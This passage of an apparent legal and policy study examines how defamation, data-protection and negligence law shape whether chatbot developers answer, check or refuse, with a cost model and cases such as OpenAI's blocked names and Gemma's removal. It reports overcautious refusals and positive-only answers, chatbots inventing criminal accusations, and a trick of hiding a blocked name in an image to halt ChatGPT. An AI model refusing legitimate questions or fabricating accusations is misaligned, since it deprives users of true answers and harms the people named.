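| Invented crime that only its subject has seen | Usually no claim; correction right in California | Correction, erasure, perhaps compensation | Correction, erasure, perhaps compensation | Duty to take reasonable steps; complaint to regulator |
| Health advice that injures the user | Product liability and negligence, both untested | Negligence | Liability without fault for new software, if the advice is not mere "information" | Negligence; perhaps defective goods |
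| Answer that only costs the user money | Difficult, especially after a warning | Only if the developer assumed responsibility | National law | Misleading conduct, unless the developer is an exempt information provider |
| False history that injures nobody | None | None | None, apart from narrow criminal laws | No compensation |

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1658, ten years too late. The signatories are dead, so no one can complain of a damaged reputation or inaccurate personal data, and the student has lost at most a mark. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, but those laws cover very few historical errors. Australia comes closest to a general rule, since its consumer regulator can seek an injunction against misleading conduct without proving that anyone lost money, but it seems very unlikely to do so over a wrong date.

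Binns and Edwards cite a survey by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, which found that EU law generally does not oblige providers of language models to tell the truth. A developer that spent money on accuracy only where it feared a lawsuit would therefore concentrate on living people and medical questions, and leave other errors, such as a wrong treaty date, uncorrected.

The total harm from such errors could still be large if millions of people read them, but each reader's share is too small to sue over. Binns and Edwards conclude that individual claims cannot address this kind of harm and suggest protecting the information environment as a whole, much as environmental law protects the air, which nobody owns.

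## When liability makes it pay to answer, to check or to refuse

An AI system that gets a treaty date wrong costs its developer nothing in court, but one that falsely accuses someone of fraud might cost it a great deal. Legal risk gives the developer a reason to check the system's answers, but also a reason to have it refuse to answer. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers can show which pays better.

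### Three policies and their prices

Suppose answering the business owner's question about the accountant earns the developer V = $0.02. Without a check, the chance that the answer contains a harmful falsehood is p = 1 in 10,000. Checking the answer against court records and other sources costs c = $0.005 and reduces that chance to q = 1 in 100,000. L is the developer's average legal expense per harmful falsehood, including the majority that never lead to a claim.

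The developer can expect to earn V − pL from an unchecked answer, V − c − qL from a checked one, and nothing if it refuses.

| Legal cost of one falsehood (L) | Unchecked answer | Checked answer | Refusal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.0190 | $0.0149 | $0 | Answer unchecked |
| $200 | $0 | $0.0130 | $0 | Check |
| $3,000 | −$0.2800 | −$0.0150 | $0 | Refuse |

Checking pays when L exceeds about $56, because the legal costs it avoids, (p − q)L, are then greater than the $0.005 cost of the check. When L exceeds $1,500, the few falsehoods the check misses cost the developer more than the answer earns, so the developer refuses to answer.

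Without a check, the developer would refuse once L passed $200, so the check keeps answers available when L is between $200 and $1,500. A cheaper check widens the range of L over which the developer checks, at both ends. If a check cost $0.001, that range would run from about $11 to $1,900. If it cost more than $0.018, or 90% of what the answer earns, the developer would never check and would switch directly from answering carelessly to refusing as L rose. In general, checking can pay only if c is less than V(1 − q/p).

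In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) warned that checking an answer by having the model revise it several times could be uneconomical, since OpenAI's chief executive had put the cost of an earlier version of ChatGPT at single-digit cents per chat.

### What makes up L

L has four parts:

L = chance of a claim × (chance of losing × damages + defence costs)

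Suppose that 1 falsehood in 10,000 leads to a claim, that each claim costs the developer $200,000 to defend, and that it loses 20% of claims and pays $100,000 in damages on each loss. L is then $22, and the developer answers without checking. If it lost 60% of claims instead, L would rise only to $26. If it still lost 20% but 1 falsehood in 2,500 led to a claim, L would be $88 and checking would pay. When defence costs are high compared with damages, a stricter standard of fault matters mainly because it encourages more people to sue.

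The accountant can sue only if she learns of the answer, and in England the risk of having to pay the developer's costs may deter her even if she does. Australian law prevents most larger companies from suing for defamation at all. German law encourages claims, because a claimant can get an injunction quickly and without proving fault. In the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, the law professor Jane Bambauer points out that careless speech on the internet used to come from billions of people, whereas AI companies are a few "deep pocket, attractive defendants".

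American claims are still rare. Eugene Volokh counted the two suits in Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* as the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in American courts. Nobody knows how many harmful falsehoods chatbots had produced by then. If American users had received a million of them, about 1 in 110,000 led to a claim, and each claim would have had to cost about $6 million for L to reach $56. If that guess is roughly right, libel law gives developers little reason to check most of the statements their products generate about Americans.

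The chance of losing depends on the rules about fault and proof. A developer is more likely to lose to the accountant in London than in Atlanta if she can show serious harm. It is unlikely to lose to an American public figure before it receives notice, but the risk is considerably higher afterwards.

Australia caps damages for non-economic loss, while Wolf River Electric has estimated its losses in Minnesota at more than $100 million. The Munich injunction threatens a fine for each breach, which makes repeating a falsehood far more expensive than stating it the first time.

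Section 230 used to keep American defence costs low by ending lawsuits early. Delaware's low bar for reaching discovery raises them. In England, a developer that wins can usually recover most of its costs.

L can therefore vary as much between people as between countries. It is very small for a private person who will never hear about the answer, and large for an activist who has lawyers and has already complained. A developer that cares only about money would refuse questions about the activist and answer questions about nearly everyone else without checking the answers. OpenAI's apparent block on Brian Hood's name fits this pattern.

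### One policy or two

Now suppose that 80% of queries come from a country where L is $10 and 20% from one where it is $3,000. If the developer sets a separate policy for each country, it answers without checking in the first and refuses in the second. It earns $0.019 on each query from the first country and nothing on the rest, an average of $0.0152 per query.

If the developer must treat everyone alike, the relevant L is the average, $608, and the best policy is to check every answer, which earns $0.0089 a query. Separation is worth about $0.0063 a query. If it costs $1 million to set up, the developer recovers that after about 159 million queries, or 16 days for a product that receives ten million such queries a day.

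Separate policies are much less attractive for users. Under the single policy, a million queries produce about 10 harmful falsehoods and no refusals. Under separate policies, they produce about 80, all in the lenient country, and 200,000 refusals in the strict one. People in the strict country are safe from false accusations but can't get true answers. The strict law improves accuracy in the lenient country only while the developer finds it too expensive or too difficult to tell the two countries apart.

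However, a single policy does not always help. If more than about half of the queries came from the strict country, the average L would exceed $1,500 and the developer would refuse everywhere.

Changes in the larger market matter most. The Live Science opinion piece *Free speech in the age of AI* recommends that American courts adopt the Munich court's distinction between pointing users to sources and composing an answer for them. If such a ruling raised L from $10 to $100 in the lenient country, the developer would start checking answers there, and the 80 falsehoods would fall to 8.

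### How confident a model has to be

Kalai and colleagues propose a similar calculation for tests of language models. The instructions would state a confidence target, t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering would then raise the model's expected score only if its chance of being right were greater than t. That threshold is 50% when the penalty is one point and 90% when it is nine points.

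Legal costs set a target in the same way. An unchecked answer pays only if the chance that it contains no harmful falsehood is greater than 1 − V/L. When L is $10, the target is 99.8%, or one falsehood in 500 answers. When L is $3,000, it is about 99.9993%, or one in 150,000. For a question about the date of the Peace of Westphalia, L is practically zero, and so is the target. The law then gives the developer an incentive to have the model guess, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Web search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still pays when the search is inconclusive.

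"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that the penalty for a wrong answer might ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Damages vary with the harm, but they are paid years later and only to the few people who sue.

Stating the target could also make separate national policies cheaper. Without a stated target, no single model is best for every penalty unless it is always right. A model that adjusts to a target in its instructions could be best for all of them. The developer could then run one model everywhere and change only the number in its instructions for each country.

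Training a model to do this has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that failed to make models behave differently for different targets, and presents a new one that trains them to adapt their decisions to the stated target. If such methods reduced the cost of separation to $10,000, the developer in the example would recover it after 1.6 million queries. But they may not be precise enough for legal targets, which would require a model to distinguish a risk of one in 500 from a risk of one in 150,000. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues suggest run from 50% to 90%.

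### What the calculation leaves out

V is only what the developer earns. The business owner may gain far more from learning that an accountant is a fraudster. Suppose an answer is worth $1 to the developer and the owner together, and L is $3,000 because courts make the developer pay for exactly the harm it causes. A checked answer then produces a net benefit of about $0.97, but the developer refuses because it receives only $0.02 of the $1 and bears all the risk.

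This complicates the case for making companies pay for the harm they cause. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *Law of Risky Agents* that the law should make AI companies bear the costs of the risks they impose on society, through standards of reasonable care in design, training and use. But if a company bears the costs and receives little of the benefit, its system will refuse too often. The opposite error also occurs, because most injured people never sue, which makes L lower than the true harm. A developer can make both errors in the same country if it is too cautious about people who sue and not cautious enough about everyone else.

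The calculation also leaves out reputation. If each harmful falsehood cost the developer another $50 in lost customers, the total in the lenient country would be $60 and checking would pay there too. Refusals also drive customers away. If each refusal cost a cent in future income, the developer would keep giving checked answers until L reached $2,500. These commercial pressures may be similar in all four legal systems, which would reduce the effect of legal differences.

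A disclaimer can reduce L without making the answers more accurate. Suppose L is $300, so the developer checks. If courts then accept a standing warning as a defence in most cases and L falls to $40, the developer stops checking and harmful falsehoods become ten times as common. Calvert hopes the law can reward warnings and accuracy together, but that depends on courts requiring both.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that checks its answers owes no damages for the falsehoods it misses if a court accepts the check as reasonable care. Ignoring defence costs, it earns $0.015 on every checked answer, however high L is, so it starts checking when L passes $50 and never has a reason to refuse. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the errors that careful checking misses, so it stops answering once L is high enough.

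This is a strong argument for negligence where true answers are valuable, but the rule has drawbacks. Someone harmed by a falsehood that the developer's check missed receives no compensation. The developer still has to pay lawyers to prove that it checked, so very frequent claims could make it refuse to answer after all. It also has no legal reason to develop a better check than the one courts require.

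### Praise as a cheap substitute for accuracy

Henderson and colleagues warn that liability for libel may encourage systems that make only positive statements about people, or none at all. They say such systems could conceal the truth about a sexual predator, and cite *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), a Californian case in which a school district had vouched for one. They also mention students who need to learn difficult historical truths. According to MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, the court in the mushroom-encyclopedia case similarly feared that people would hold back their ideas if they could be sued over them.

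Filtering out criticism is easier than checking whether it is true. According to Henderson and colleagues, in 2023 several models could classify text as positive or negative with more than 97% accuracy on a popular benchmark, but results for automated fact-checking were mixed.

Suppose that a positive-only answer carries no legal risk but earns only $0.012, because some users notice that it is worthless. It is then more profitable than a checked answer once L exceeds $300, and always more profitable than refusing. A business owner who asks about an accountant who is in fact a fraudster would read that he is excellent. That is worse for her than a refusal, which would at least send her to another source.

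The risk of losing true statements depends on what a check can settle. Court records show whether the accountant has a conviction, so a careful developer can check them and answer, and it refuses only when L is very high. But no database shows whether she harassed a colleague in private. For that accusation, q is hardly lower than p, so the check is useless and the developer refuses once L passes $200. The burden of proof makes this worse in England, Australia and Germany, where a developer has reason to suppress even a true accusation that it cannot prove.

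### A safe harbour for careful design

Henderson and colleagues want to keep some liability without making refusing to answer the safest policy. They would drop the state-of-mind requirements for defamation by AI and ask only whether the developer designed its system with standard practices for reducing false statements. A developer that followed agreed best practices would have a safe harbour. For example, a search engine presented as reporting what is on the internet should not rely purely on text generation.

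Under current American rules, a company that uses human feedback to correct a particular kind of falsehood may create evidence that it knew about the problem. Henderson and colleagues also argue that a good-faith effort to remove false statements should not increase a developer's liability. For errors that persist, they suggest a notice-and-takedown procedure, and Volokh has proposed a similar duty to block falsehoods after notice.

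The safe harbour works much like the negligence rule in the calculation, and it would give developers more certainty. Its effect on true statements depends on which practices qualify. If most companies block questions about private people, a court or regulator might accept blocking as standard practice, and the safe harbour would reward the refusals it was supposed to prevent. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge from experience with copyright takedowns that complaints can also lead to the removal of accurate information, so they would require more than an unsupported allegation.

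There is also a constitutional obstacle in the United States. Margot Kaminski, reviewing related proposals in Jotwell, points out that in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind so that fear of liability would not deter lawful speech. She doubts that a design-based claim could avoid the actual malice requirement under that approach, though she sees some room for it. Henderson and colleagues reply that limits meant to protect human debate seem less applicable to systems that have no state of mind.

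### Less liability for chatbot speech

Bambauer instead begins by asking whether a developer owes the injured person a duty of care at all. She is concerned mainly with physical harm, such as poisoning after bad advice about mushrooms. Without a duty, the claim fails early, even if the person could prove that the developer was careless.

Her answer depends on which existing relationship a chatbot resembles. If it is like a book, the developer owes the reader little. The developer of a specialised medical system might owe the duties of a professional adviser. Bambauer also considers comparing developers to parents who fail to supervise "wandering precocious children". A court would then focus on how the company finds and corrects recurring problems. In a passage quoted in the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*, she concludes that courts should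 start by treating AI output like search results or mass media.

This presumption protects true statements well, because L is close to zero when claims fail at the first stage. But a developer that faces no claims has no legal reason to check, and the comparison with a book is weak for a product that answers one person's question about his own symptoms. Bambauer warns that existing rules on duty could be too broad, too narrow or both. Her comparison with supervision seems more promising for general chatbots, because liability would depend on what the developer did about errors it could have found. Nina Brown's proposal, which Kaminski reviews alongside Bambauer's, would apply a similar standard to defamation, treating a model as defective if, for instance, its developer used datasets full of falsehoods or failed to test it.

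In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) also argue for limiting liability for defamation, to leave "breathing space" for hallucinations as the law does for some human mistakes. Developers would have to warn users and keep search records for a limited time, and the law would then treat them as distributors of information. The records would help people like the accountant to prove how many users saw an accusation. The warning is weaker, because it reduces L without changing p. The case for breathing space is also weaker if a model can learn to admit that it doesn't know, as Kalai and colleagues maintain.

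### A duty to be truthful

None of these proposals would do much about the wrong treaty date, because each still depends on an injured person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call errors of this kind careless speech. The term covers subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone, which can gradually damage science, education and public debate. They argue that developers now build guardrails to reduce their own liability and do not treat truth as an overriding requirement.

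Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would require developers to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public in decisions on contentious topics. It would apply to general chatbots as well as specialised ones, and nobody would have to prove an individual loss.

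The proposal covers errors that private lawsuits miss, but it would be hard to enforce. Someone must decide which sources are representative and how much inaccuracy is too much. A wide range of sources may also repeat the same mistake. Wachter and colleagues don't want any public or private body to be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty they propose concerns how a system arrives at its answers, so a regulator could check compliance without ruling on each disputed fact. But a developer that feared penalties for careless answers might make its system avoid contentious subjects or hedge so much that its answers became useless.

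*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more definite standard, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would judge disputed statements afterwards. Neither would need to establish intent or harm, and Evans and colleagues expect that assessing whether a statement is true would be cheaper than tracing its consequences. In the calculation, this amounts to charging for a falsehood even when L is zero.

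They would keep the standard low at first and raise it as systems improved, so that meeting it did not make most uses too expensive. Some applications might still disappear, which they consider right where an error would be especially harmful. They accept that a truthful system may refuse to comment, for example to protect privacy, but it must refuse consistently, or its refusals will reveal the answer. If a chatbot answered questions about honest accountants and refused only those about suspected fraudsters, the business owner would soon learn what a refusal meant.

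The greater danger is that the people who judge truth may be wrong or may serve a government. Evans and colleagues take the risk of political capture seriously. They note that a health agency would have found it hard to use a certified system in mid-2020 to tell people that COVID-19 was airborne. The statement was true, but an adjudicator following official advice at the time might have penalised it. They suggest that adjudicators concentrate on egregious falsehoods, give little weight to their own precedents and let systems present unconventional views with suitable caveats. They also consider making certification optional, which would leave uncertified systems free to answer. This would be less open to censorship, but it would improve accuracy only as far as customers were willing to pay for it.

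## What companies changed: blocked names, withdrawn models and checks against sources

A developer that finds it cheaper to refuse than to check can easily respond to a complaint by stopping its product from writing the complainant's name. OpenAI has done this with a few people. Google has removed a model from one of its websites and replaced a disputed search summary. Few other changes are public, and the companies have explained their changes so briefly that timing is often the only evidence of whether the law caused them.

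### The names that stopped ChatGPT

On 26 November 2024 Reddit users began asking why ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". Within days people had found five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. When one of these names came up, ChatGPT showed an error message such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Indirect requests also failed. 404 Media got the error even when it told ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left.

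The block was a separate filter on ChatGPT's output, and the model could still generate the names. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, reports in an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025) that ChatGPT sometimes stopped halfway through his name but worked normally if the name included his middle initial. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no error in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their products. Those products could still repeat whatever falsehood had led OpenAI to block a name in ChatGPT.

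The table lists the six names and a seventh, the cartoonist Ted Rall, who reported in 2025 that ChatGPT would not write his name either.

| Name | Who he is | Known complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Formal notice threatening a defamation suit, March 2023 |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection regulator | Requests under the GDPR |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Public article, April 2023; no legal claim |
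| Ted Rall | American cartoonist | Newspaper article, 2023; no reported legal claim |
| Jonathan Zittrain | American law professor | None |
| David Faber | American news anchor | None reported |
| David Mayer | Many people | None reported; OpenAI called the block a mistake |

Only Hood and Scorza had made a legal demand, as far as anyone has reported. Hood's case is the best evidence that defamation law caused a block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that a reader pointed out that his name triggered an error about a month after he threatened to sue, which is consistent with the 28 days his lawyers had given OpenAI. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements before the deadline. If so, the agreement did not end the matter, because Hood did not drop his complaint until February 2024.

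Scorza relied on a different law, the GDPR. He had explained on social media how to use it to make OpenAI delete a person's data, and OpenAI seems to have responded by blocking his name.

The other names fit a legal explanation less well. ChatGPT wrote "Mark Walters" without difficulty when Ars Technica tested it, although Walters was suing OpenAI for libel at the time, so the company was not simply blocking everyone who threatened it in court. Zittrain's name was blocked although he had never complained. OpenAI told him that it had spot-checked the names of a few professors around 2023 and added his to the list because of the fabrications it saw. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, wrote that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him about the harassment story ChatGPT invented.

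OpenAI does not mention defamation in its public statements. A spokesman told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024) that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", but he would not discuss individual cases. The company blamed the David Mayer block on a tool that had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted it in early December 2024. It gave Zittrain a fuller explanation, saying that the filter covered a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making things up about the person. It described the filter as an early-2023 patch and said it planned something more refined.

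The second reason comes close to an admission that libel was a concern, since a libel claimant would sue over repeated false statements about them. But a company might also block a name to avoid embarrassment. The law probably caused the blocks on Hood and Scorza. For Turley, Rall and Zittrain, OpenAI may have been trying to prevent claims that nobody had yet made, and there is no evidence about Faber.

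### A block without borders

The blocks seem to have applied across national borders. American journalists got the error for Hood, who had complained under Australian law, and for Scorza, who had relied on European law. The British newspaper The Independent reported the same errors in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Nobody appears to have tested the names systematically from different countries, so there may be exceptions.

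The single worldwide policy in the cost model's example gave everyone more accurate answers, but here OpenAI responded to an Australian notice and an Italian request with a filter that left Americans with no answer at all. Filtering a few names costs so little that OpenAI had no reason to build separate versions for different countries and little reason to try anything better.

The filter mostly harmed people other than OpenAI. It blocked the name David Mayer no matter whom it referred to, so a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, as Ars Technica pointed out. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had spent his last years trying to separate his identity from that of a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list who had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the block was connected to him.

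The filter also gave strangers a way to interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could likewise have added a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

People whose names were blocked became less visible in ChatGPT's answers. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. Turley noted that no established American precedent gives a person the right to be mentioned, so he would have little basis to sue over the omission. Techdirt called blocking perhaps the least costly way to avoid nuisance threats, but did not think it could last. Blocking can work for seven names, but blocking thousands would make ChatGPT break off many ordinary conversations.

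It is unclear whether any of the names are still blocked. On 25 April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, still got the error when it asked about Turley. In May 2025 Rall described the same result for his own name in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*. Both had a grievance against OpenAI, but the test was simple enough for anyone to repeat. No later test was found.

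### Gemma leaves AI Studio

Google went further than blocking a name after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained about Gemma, the open model that also produced some of the statements in Robby Starbuck's lawsuit. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she had questioned a Google representative at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about fabricated news articles that linked Starbuck and her to child abuse allegations. She then found that Gemma would also invent a criminal accusation against her, describing sexual misconduct during a political campaign, with the wrong years and events that never happened.

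On Friday 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive calling Gemma's output "an act of defamation". Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google did not mention her in the announcement. It said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions and was ending access there "to prevent this confusion", as quoted in Analytics Insight's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Marsha Blackburn Defamation Storm*.

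Blackburn's letter gave Google a legal reason to act. She is a public figure, and the letter notified Google of a specific falsehood, so any repetition could have become evidence of actual malice. But political pressure better explains how quickly Google acted. Starbuck's letters had reached its legal department that summer, yet Google had left Gemma on the site. Blackburn could question the company in public, and on 3 November she accused it of "targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025). She wrote again on 21 November to complain that Google had not given her a meaningful answer, but there are no reports that she has sued.

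None of the reports describes the removal as limited to the United States. If it applied everywhere, an American senator's complaint changed what British and Australian developers could use.

The removal did not make Gemma more accurate, but it changed who was likely to read its answers. Developers could still reach the model through the API, as Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes, and people who had downloaded it kept their copies. A member of the public who asks a website about a senator may believe the answer, whereas a developer who connects to a raw model is more likely to know that it makes things up. The removal therefore reduced Google's legal risk, because a libel claim is less promising when fewer readers are likely to believe the false statement.

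### What happened to the Munich summaries

The Munich publishers got something closer to a correction. After their lawyers complained on 2 February 2026, Google's AI Overviews eventually stopped including the accusations against them. According to Munich Regional Court I, later Overviews for the same search contained an explicit warning not to confuse the publishing house with the dubious firm. Google told the court that a revision "carried out via machine learning" had removed the old text.

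This was a much better result than a blocked name. People could still find out about the publishers, and the new text addressed the mistake in the old one. The result also weakens the argument that developers must either let a falsehood stand or suppress everything about a person. A search summary should generally be easier to correct than the answer of a chatbot that relies on its training, as in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, where OpenAI had no page to remove. The operator of a search summary can change which pages the model receives or what instructions come with them.

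But Google was slow to fix the text. A similar version was still appearing eight days after the complaint, and the new wording followed sometime before the judgment of 28 May. Google did not explain what it had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the change would work for other companies.

Legal pressure probably contributed to the change, though it is hard to be sure because overviews vary by themselves, as the two in the lawsuit did. The explicit warning about confusion matches the publishers' complaint so exactly that chance is an unlikely explanation, and Google itself described a deliberate revision. The pressure came from German lawyers' letters and a pending application, before any court had ruled.

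The repair may not last either. Google could not rule out that the old statements would return, and James Keene said the falsehood he had complained about came back about a year later.

The warning may also do a little harm, because a customer who had never heard of the other firm now learns that people might confuse the publishing house with a dubious company. A summary that only described the publishers would have been better still.

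The searches were in German on google.de, and nobody has reported what users in other countries saw. Google asked the court to limit any order to Germany, but the court refused.

### Retrieving a page and checking a sentence

The Overviews about the publishers and about Wolf River Electric were both false, even though both cited sources. This can happen because a system can find a relevant page without checking its own sentences against it.

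A product such as AI Overviews first retrieves pages that contain words similar to the search or deal with a similar subject. The model then writes an answer using those pages, and the product attaches links to individual sentences. A link may mean only that the page was on the right topic. The Minnesota attorney general's press release was highly relevant to a search about a local solar company and a lawsuit, even though it did not mention Wolf River.

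A checking program has to start from the finished sentence, split it into separate claims, find the passage that is supposed to support each one, and test whether the claim follows from the passage. "Wolf River is facing a lawsuit from the attorney general" requires a lawsuit, the attorney general as claimant and Wolf River as defendant. The press release supports only the first two. A program that scores similarity would rate the match as good because most of the words fit. A proper check would reject the sentence because the press release doesn't support the claim that Wolf River is the defendant.

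The developer must then decide whether to delete a claim that fails, rewrite it to match the source or search again. Deleting it is a small refusal that protects Wolf River and leaves the rest of the answer intact.

The check can also miss a false claim if the cited page repeats it. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that AI Overviews cite AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the retrieved search results. If one model invents a conviction for the accountant and a website publishes it, a second model can cite that website and pass the check.

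### How often the sources support the answer

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search products. The researchers gave each product an extract from a news article and asked it to identify the headline, publisher, date and link, according to Altiorem's *AI search has a citation problem*. Fortune (2025) reports that more than 60% of the answers were wrong. Search Engine Roundtable's *Study* reports that Perplexity got 37% of the queries wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*.

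Those products are now old, and tracing an extract to its article is an unusual task. The result is still relevant to the defence that readers can check the links, because readers cannot use a link to a page that does not exist. The products also seldom reported that they could not find the article.

Another audit examined whether the listed sources supported the answers given by AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which read many pages and write long reports. About a third of the answers lacked reliable support, according to BroBible's *Study*. The auditors found that adding sources or writing longer answers did not reliably improve accuracy or support. This makes sense if the weak point is checking, because a system that uses twenty unchecked pages has more chances to confuse two people than one that uses four.

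The most detailed figures for Google come from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi analysed 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of factual questions. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

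Oumi says its software captured each Overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited pages. Oumi used GPT-5 to assess whether the answer was correct, and its own model, HallOumi++, to assess whether the cited pages supported each sentence. It checked some of these assessments by hand to estimate how often the two models were wrong, and adjusted for those errors.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
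|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 40% |

Wrong answers therefore fell by two-fifths, but the share of answers that were both right and confirmable from the links also fell. One explanation is that the newer model had learned more in training and relied less on the pages, adding links to sentences it would have written anyway. Such a model will usually be right about well-known subjects. It will have learned little about an accountant with one directory listing, so it may invent details, and a link beside them makes them look researched.

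The rise in unsupported answers may look worse than it is, because part of it could be due to longer answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* quotes a definition that counts an answer as unsupported if the linked sites did not completely support it. A longer answer is more likely to fail that test. If the pages support each sentence 90% of the time, independently of the others, a two-sentence answer passes 81% of the time and a five-sentence answer only 59%.

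In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson objected more broadly that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors and did not reflect what people search for. Oumi checked a sample by hand, which weakens the first objection, but it also used its own product as the judge. Errors in the benchmark could make correct Overviews look wrong, but they would affect both rounds and would not explain why support got worse. The Decoder points out that the study also did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

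The third objection is the strongest. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a sample closer to real use, putting 55,393 trending queries in 19 subject categories to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. But trending queries would include very few questions about private people. Neither kind of sample can show how often Overviews falsely accuse somebody of a crime, which matters most for defamation. Overviews could get 9% of difficult trivia questions wrong but make false accusations much less often, or make them often about people who share a name with a criminal.

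The figures do not show that legal pressure led Google to check its answers more carefully. Wolf River and Starbuck had both sued by the second round, yet the answers agreed with their links less often than in the first. The figures also can't show what the Munich injunction changed, because Oumi finished testing more than three months before the judgment. No later round was found, nor any company statement attributing a new source check to a court case.

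### The comparison nobody has published

Testing whether liability law changes what a product tells its users would require people in different countries to ask it the same questions about the same individuals. No such study was found, so the evidence cannot show whether ChatGPT or Google gives more careful answers about a named person to users in London than to users in Atlanta. The blocked names suggest that OpenAI did not adjust its filter by country, but a handful of names is weak evidence about a product's ordinary answers.

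ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a different kind of refusal. A study it reports, published in July, found that major models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Much of this criticism is true, and governments may encourage the refusals without any threat of a libel suit. Government encouragement and the threat of a suit can overlap, because some governments use defamation law against their critics. A study of liability should therefore leave out heads of government and ask about people like the accountant.

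Researchers could also mistake an effect of language for an effect of national law. A chatbot might be less accurate about the accountant in German than in English because a German question retrieves different pages and draws on different training text. Zittrain also noted that answers could in theory vary by person as well as by region. The same user can even get different answers when asking the same question twice.

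A good study would keep the language constant across locations. Researchers could ask questions in English from Leeds, Sydney and Atlanta on the same day, using new accounts and repeating each question many times. They could also ask questions in German from Munich, Vienna and Zurich before and after a ruling like the one in Munich. Half the names should belong to people who have complained and half to similar people who have not, because developers have the strongest legal reason to act after they receive notice.

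Researchers could detect differences in refusals fairly easily. About 700 questions per country would usually be enough to show that a product refused 10% of questions in one country and 15% in another. False accusations are much rarer, so researchers would need more than 100,000 questions per country to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 (the cost model's rates for unchecked and checked answers), and somebody would have to verify every accusation. The developers could make the comparison far more easily from their own logs, but no published comparison of that kind was found either.

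## Whether a developer can choose its law: courts, enforcement and leaving a market

A strict national law changes a developer's incentives only if claimants can enforce it against that developer. Most large developers are American, so a claimant in Leeds, Munich or Melbourne must find a court that will hear the case, persuade it to apply a favourable law, and then enforce the judgment against a company whose staff and servers may be on another continent. The developer can try to avoid liability at each of these steps.

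### Finding a court

Suppose the accountant lives in Munich and the developer has its European headquarters in Dublin. She can sue in Dublin, but the EU's Brussels I Regulation also lets her sue where the harm occurred. For falsehoods online, that includes the country where the victim has her "centre of interests", usually where she lives and works. Munich Regional Court I applied this rule to the publishers in a few lines, because their registered office was in Munich and people there could view the Overviews.

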